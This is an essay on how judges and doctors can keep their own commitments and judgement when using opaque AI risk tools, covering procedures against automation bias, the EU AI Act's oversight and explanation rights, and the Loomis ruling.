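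A record of accurate predictions does not justify breaking a commitment about priorities. A hospital may have promised to put the sickest patients first when beds are short, while its software recommends the patients who would gain the most years of life. Even if the software predicted those years perfectly, the hospital would have no reason to think that years gained matter more than sickness. The recommendation might prompt the staff to discuss their policy again, and an argument about fairness or need could then persuade them to change it.

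Promises and prohibitions leave the least room for acting on unexplained advice. Suppose a doctor has promised a patient with lung disease never to put her on a ventilator. Months later, a system with an excellent record estimates that the patient has a 90% chance of full recovery after a few days on one. If the patient is awake, the doctor should tell her, because she can release the doctor from the promise. The estimate can matter to her even if she doesn't know how the system works.

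If the patient is unconscious, it matters why she refused. If she was afraid of spending her last weeks on a machine with no hope of recovery, her refusal rested partly on a belief about her chances, so the prediction is relevant to what she wanted. If she had said she would refuse whatever the odds, neither the prediction nor a complete explanation of it changes anything.

Most people would also break a promise to prevent a catastrophe, and an unexplained warning might be the only sign that one is coming. It is often sensible to delay if waiting would do little harm. If a system predicts that a patient will die without a risky operation that her doctor has ruled out, the doctor can order another scan instead of operating on unexplained advice or ignoring the warning.

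The bail judge's promise combines all three kinds of commitment. The county's tool doesn't compare jail with release, so its score can't refute the factual belief behind her promise. The score also can't show that she weighs the two mistakes wrongly, or free her from what she told voters. The 19-year-old's score is 35%, and it falls to 14% when his recorded age is changed to 40, so she should release him, with conditions if they would help. If the tool's warnings have made her doubt the promise, she can look for better evidence about what jail does to young people. If that evidence persuades her, she can withdraw the promise publicly before she jails anyone on the new view.

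## Which procedures and laws keep the decision with the person responsible for it?

The bail judge could reach a sound decision about the 19-year-old because she knew the tool's threshold, had tested the effect of his age and had time to think about her promise. On an ordinary morning, with a few minutes for each defendant, she would have little of this knowledge or time. Courts and hospitals need routines that protect a decision-maker's judgement when she is busy, and researchers have tested some.

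| Procedure | Problem it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Record your own view before seeing the advice | People stay close to the first figure they see | Tested, mostly with lay people |
| Record your priorities before the tool arrives | Values drift over months | Proposed |
| Ask for the strongest case on each side | One-sided arguments persuade even when wrong | Tested on factual questions |
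| See evidence for and against, with no verdict | The verdict becomes the default | Early experiments |
| Pause before or after the advice | People accept advice without thinking | Tested with lay people |
| Design advice for people who follow only part of it | Half-followed plans can fail | Proofs and simulations |
| Label the values a system favours | Nobody can see its priorities | Proposed |

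### Deciding before looking

The simplest protection is to have people write down their own view before they see the advice. According to Noti and Chen, this produced the most accurate human predictions in Green and Chen's earlier bail experiment. When Noti and Chen repeated it, participants who wrote down their view first scored 0.770 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while people without advice scored 0.719. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, so participants would have done better by copying it.

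People who have committed themselves to an answer may be slow to abandon it. The algorithm's prediction was more accurate 42% of the time, but participants accepted it only about 30% of the time. Having people record their own answers first loses some accuracy, but it gives a court or hospital a reliable log of disagreements. The mock-jury experiments suggest that it also makes a radiologist safer from lawsuits.

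The judge needs a record of her priorities that is separate from her estimates. Her first estimates could drift towards the tool's, as participants' did, and she would then record the changed estimates as her own view. Before the tool arrives, she could write down her 50% risk threshold for jailing defendants under 21. If she later jailed one whose risk she had put at 35%, her clerk could show her the entry.

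The Anthropic trial offers some support for setting a standard in advance, but writing down a threshold is politically risky. An elected judge may not want to say how many wrongful detentions she would accept to prevent one violent crime.

### Hearing both sides

A decision-maker can also ask for the strongest case on each side. This helped people answer factual questions in the AI debate experiments, but those experiments didn't test whether it helps people keep to their own values.

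Giving both sides equal space can make a weak case look stronger than it is. If 95 of 100 similar patients have pneumonia and five have heart failure, two polished paragraphs of the same length could convince a doctor that the two diagnoses are equally likely, so she needs to see the numbers next to the arguments.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes decision aids that don't recommend an answer. He argues that most decision aids recommend one and then justify it, which leaves people little to do except accept or reject it. In his alternative, "evaluative AI", the person chooses which options to consider and the system shows the evidence for and against each one.

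For the 78-year-old who can't breathe, the earlier system listed only the signs of heart failure. An evaluative system would let the doctor ask about pneumonia too. It might show that his fever suggests pneumonia rather than heart failure, while his swollen ankles suggest the opposite. The doctor would have to weigh these findings herself, which takes longer than reading a recommendation.

Le, Miller and colleagues tested one version in 2024. People decided more accurately with it than with a recommendation and relied on the system less, though underreliance rose slightly. Some opacity remains, because a model still selects the evidence and weights each item. If its training data had led it to give swollen ankles too much weight, the doctor would see the weight but not the reason for it.

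### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out, that interrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

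Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others, in the forcing conditions, first had to click a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
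| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think more than tripled their success on meals where the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. Their overall success barely changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people who were forced to think were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw the advice immediately. A hospital would benefit from forcing people to think only if the mistakes this prevented were worse than the ones it added.

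The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly. Participants rated them as more complex than the ordinary interfaces, and people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that let its staff vote for the interface they liked most might therefore choose one that misleads them.

The benefits also varied between participants. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy mental effort got the whole task right, including the best replacement, 11% of the time with a forcing design and 2% without one. For the others, the rates were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can increase mental load and lower performance or trust.

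A 30-second wait per case would take 20 minutes of a judge's morning if she had 40 cases. A button that reveals the advice on request would take less time, but she might press it only when she wanted support for a decision she had already made.

### Advice for people who will follow only part of it

Developers usually design advice on the assumption that people will follow all of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study decisions with several steps and describe what people actually do as a mixture:

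actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy

Here θ is the adherence level, from 0 (always keeping to one's usual practice) to 1 (always following the advice).

Suppose a system advises a doctor to stop a patient's old drug today and start a new one tomorrow. Doing both scores 100, and her usual practice of keeping the old drug scores 70. Doing only one scores 0, because the patient then gets either no drug or two drugs that interact badly. If she follows each step 80% of the time, independently, she does both 64% of the time and neither 4% of the time. Her average score is then 66.8, which is lower than the 70 she would get without the system.

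Suppose the system could instead recommend a higher dose of the old drug, a single step that scores 85. At the same 80% adherence, the average would be 82. Raising the dose is therefore the best recommendation, even though switching drugs is the best treatment.

London Business School's *The best decisions are not the best advice* (2024) says that advice calculated this way improves on both unaided practice and advice that ignores partial adherence. Its evidence is proofs and simulations. The closest field result Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite is from Alibaba's warehouses, where the company changed its box-size recommendations for orders that workers were likely to repack. Workers departed from the recommendations 19.3% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

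The method is a problem for commitments because it does not account for why people depart from advice. A doctor who keeps the old drug because her patient asked her to counts the same as one who keeps it out of habit. The adjusted advice is also more opaque, because a doctor who reads "raise the dose" can't tell that the system rated switching drugs higher. If she had known, she might have followed both steps carefully. A system that adjusts its advice should therefore also show what it would recommend to someone who followed it completely.

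### Labels that disclose values

Medical software can favour particular values without anyone noticing. In *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (2026), Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends an MRI scan, while an insurer's system recommends waiting and physical therapy. A doctor could defend either recommendation on medical grounds, so she may not notice the financial interest behind it.

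To produce a proposed label called Values In the Model, testers would give an AI system a large set of invented cases in which values conflict, such as whether to place a feeding tube in a young woman with anorexia who refuses it. Doctors, patients, insurers and others would answer the same cases. The label would show which group's answers are closest to the system's, whether the system tends to intervene or wait, and whether its developers deliberately gave it a viewpoint.

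Cases like the feeding-tube one have no answer key because clinicians disagree about them. In that case, 47% favored protecting the woman's autonomy and 53% favored preventing imminent harm. The 14 language models also disagreed. A label that matched most patients' views could still mislead a doctor about a particular patient.

A similar label on the county's bail tool could show that the tool counts one wrongful release as heavily as four wrongful detentions. The judge would then know, before her first case, that the tool's threshold conflicts with her promise. But the proposal includes no trial showing that people read such labels or decide differently because of them. Someone would also have to keep replacing the test cases, because developers may train later models on them.

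### What the EU's AI Act requires

Most of these procedures are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the oversight rule, which applies mainly to providers, the companies that supply the systems. Providers must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation.

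That protects the power to override without requiring anyone to form an independent view first. The Act requires more for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. Organisations may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can warn a judge about automation bias, but the court decides how much time she has for each case. Awareness may also be a weak remedy. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases did.

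Enforcement will be difficult too. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that regulators still lack clear standards for judging whether oversight is "effective" or whether an overseer recognises her own bias. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have separate duties. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) lists duties to provide competent human oversight, tell people about the use of AI, and inform or consult workers.

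Most of these high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

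The Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. A résumé filter that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside these rules for years. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the Act lets people demand an explanation of some decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output (European Commission, *Article 86*). The decision must affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, Europe's consumer organisation, argues in its position paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI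 decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

The article doesn't clearly require the deployer to explain how the model calculated its result. But a loan consultant who blamed inflation when the software had refused the loan would fail to explain the software's role, so the right to an explanation could expose invented reasons even if the model stays opaque.

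It is unclear when people can start using this right. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual that predates the Omnibus, gives the start date as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not the chapter containing Article 86. An applicant rejected for a job in October 2026 could argue that the right already exists, and the employer could reply that no system yet counts as high-risk.

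The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. AlgoSoc suggests that Article 86 may add little in practice, since it covers only high-risk systems and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. But the GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so Article 86 could matter more where a person makes the final choice with an AI's advice.

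The EU Court of Justice explained the GDPR right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her credit profile from her data. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

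That would be a counterfactual explanation, much like changing the defendant's age in the commitment test.

The credit company had relied on trade secrecy, but the court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. National law can't automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved. The AI Omnibus leaves the right to know in place, because the amended Act still contains a provision that it does not affect the GDPR. In November 2025, the Commission separately proposed changes to the GDPR's article on automated decisions.

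### What the Loomis ruling allows

Eric Loomis had less success in Wisconsin when he challenged the use of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool whose method is a trade secret, in his sentencing. The state's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge who considers a score must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

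The court required presentence reports to include written warnings about the tool's secrecy and original purpose. The warnings must also tell judges that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, which left the ruling in place.

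The duty to give independent reasons is more useful than the warnings because an appeal court can examine those reasons. But a judge could appear to comply by looking for reasons after seeing the score. A record of her view before she saw it would make this easier to detect.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that human oversight rules can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect, such as spotting and correcting an algorithm's errors. The rules give officials a reason to adopt flawed systems, since a person is supposedly there to catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that built it.

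In Loomis, the court allowed judges to consider a score calculated with a secret formula, partly because they kept their discretion and received warnings about the score. But neither discretion nor warnings let a judge find an error in a formula she can't see.

Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would be able to review that evidence before the agency adopts the system. For the bail tool, the county would have to test whether judges make better decisions with it, instead of assuming that they will reject its bad advice.

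In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are often unreliable and sees this as a reason to design oversight differently. Because democracies don't assume every official will be competent or honest, they limit officials' terms, make them justify their decisions and require some decisions to be collective. Laux would apply similar principles to the people who oversee AI. For example, a county could have a rotating panel review a sample of each judge's decisions.

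The two positions are compatible, and Green's demand for evidence seems right. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and claims there is no evidence that oversight works. That is too strong, since forcing functions did help people reject wrong advice, although those people still did worse than people with no AI.

Much of the evidence against human oversight also concerns accuracy, which is only part of what the person responsible for a decision protects. Virginia's judges used their discretion to stay lenient with young defendants, so a state that removed that discretion to improve predictions would also change its policy on punishment.

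### A record of the decision

The judge could combine several of these procedures in a short record. Nobody has tested this combination, and her initial estimate in this example is invented.

| Entry | What she writes for the 19-year-old |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Detain defendants under 21 only when the danger is clear; threshold 50% |
| Own view before the advice | Danger not clear; risk about 30% |
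| Recommendation | "Detain"; risk 35%; county threshold 20% |
| Kind of conflict | Values: she accepts the prediction but not the county's threshold |
| Tests run | Changing his age to 40 lowers the risk to 14% |
| Outcome and reason | Release, on condition that he stays away from the man he fought. A 35% risk is not a clear danger, and much of it depends on his age |

The order of the entries matters most. If the software hides the recommendation until she completes the first two, she can't adjust them to match it. She also has to give the reason she acted on, in words she could read to the defendant or to someone the 19-year-old later harmed.

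She doesn't have time to complete the full record for every defendant. For most, she could enter only her own view, the recommendation and the outcome. She would complete the rest when she disagreed with the tool, and for a random tenth of the cases where they agreed, because she wouldn't disagree over a conflict she hadn't noticed. With 40 defendants and ten disagreements, she would complete 13 full records, which would take 26 minutes at two minutes each. The county could save some of that time by having the software run the age test for every defendant under 21.

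Judges could still fill in the record by rote. If a judge wrote "danger not clear; risk about 30%" for every young defendant, a reader couldn't tell from the entries whether she had read the files. A reviewer could check whether her estimates vary with the evidence and whether she gives similar reasons for defendants of different races. The court could also add to the record what happened after each release.
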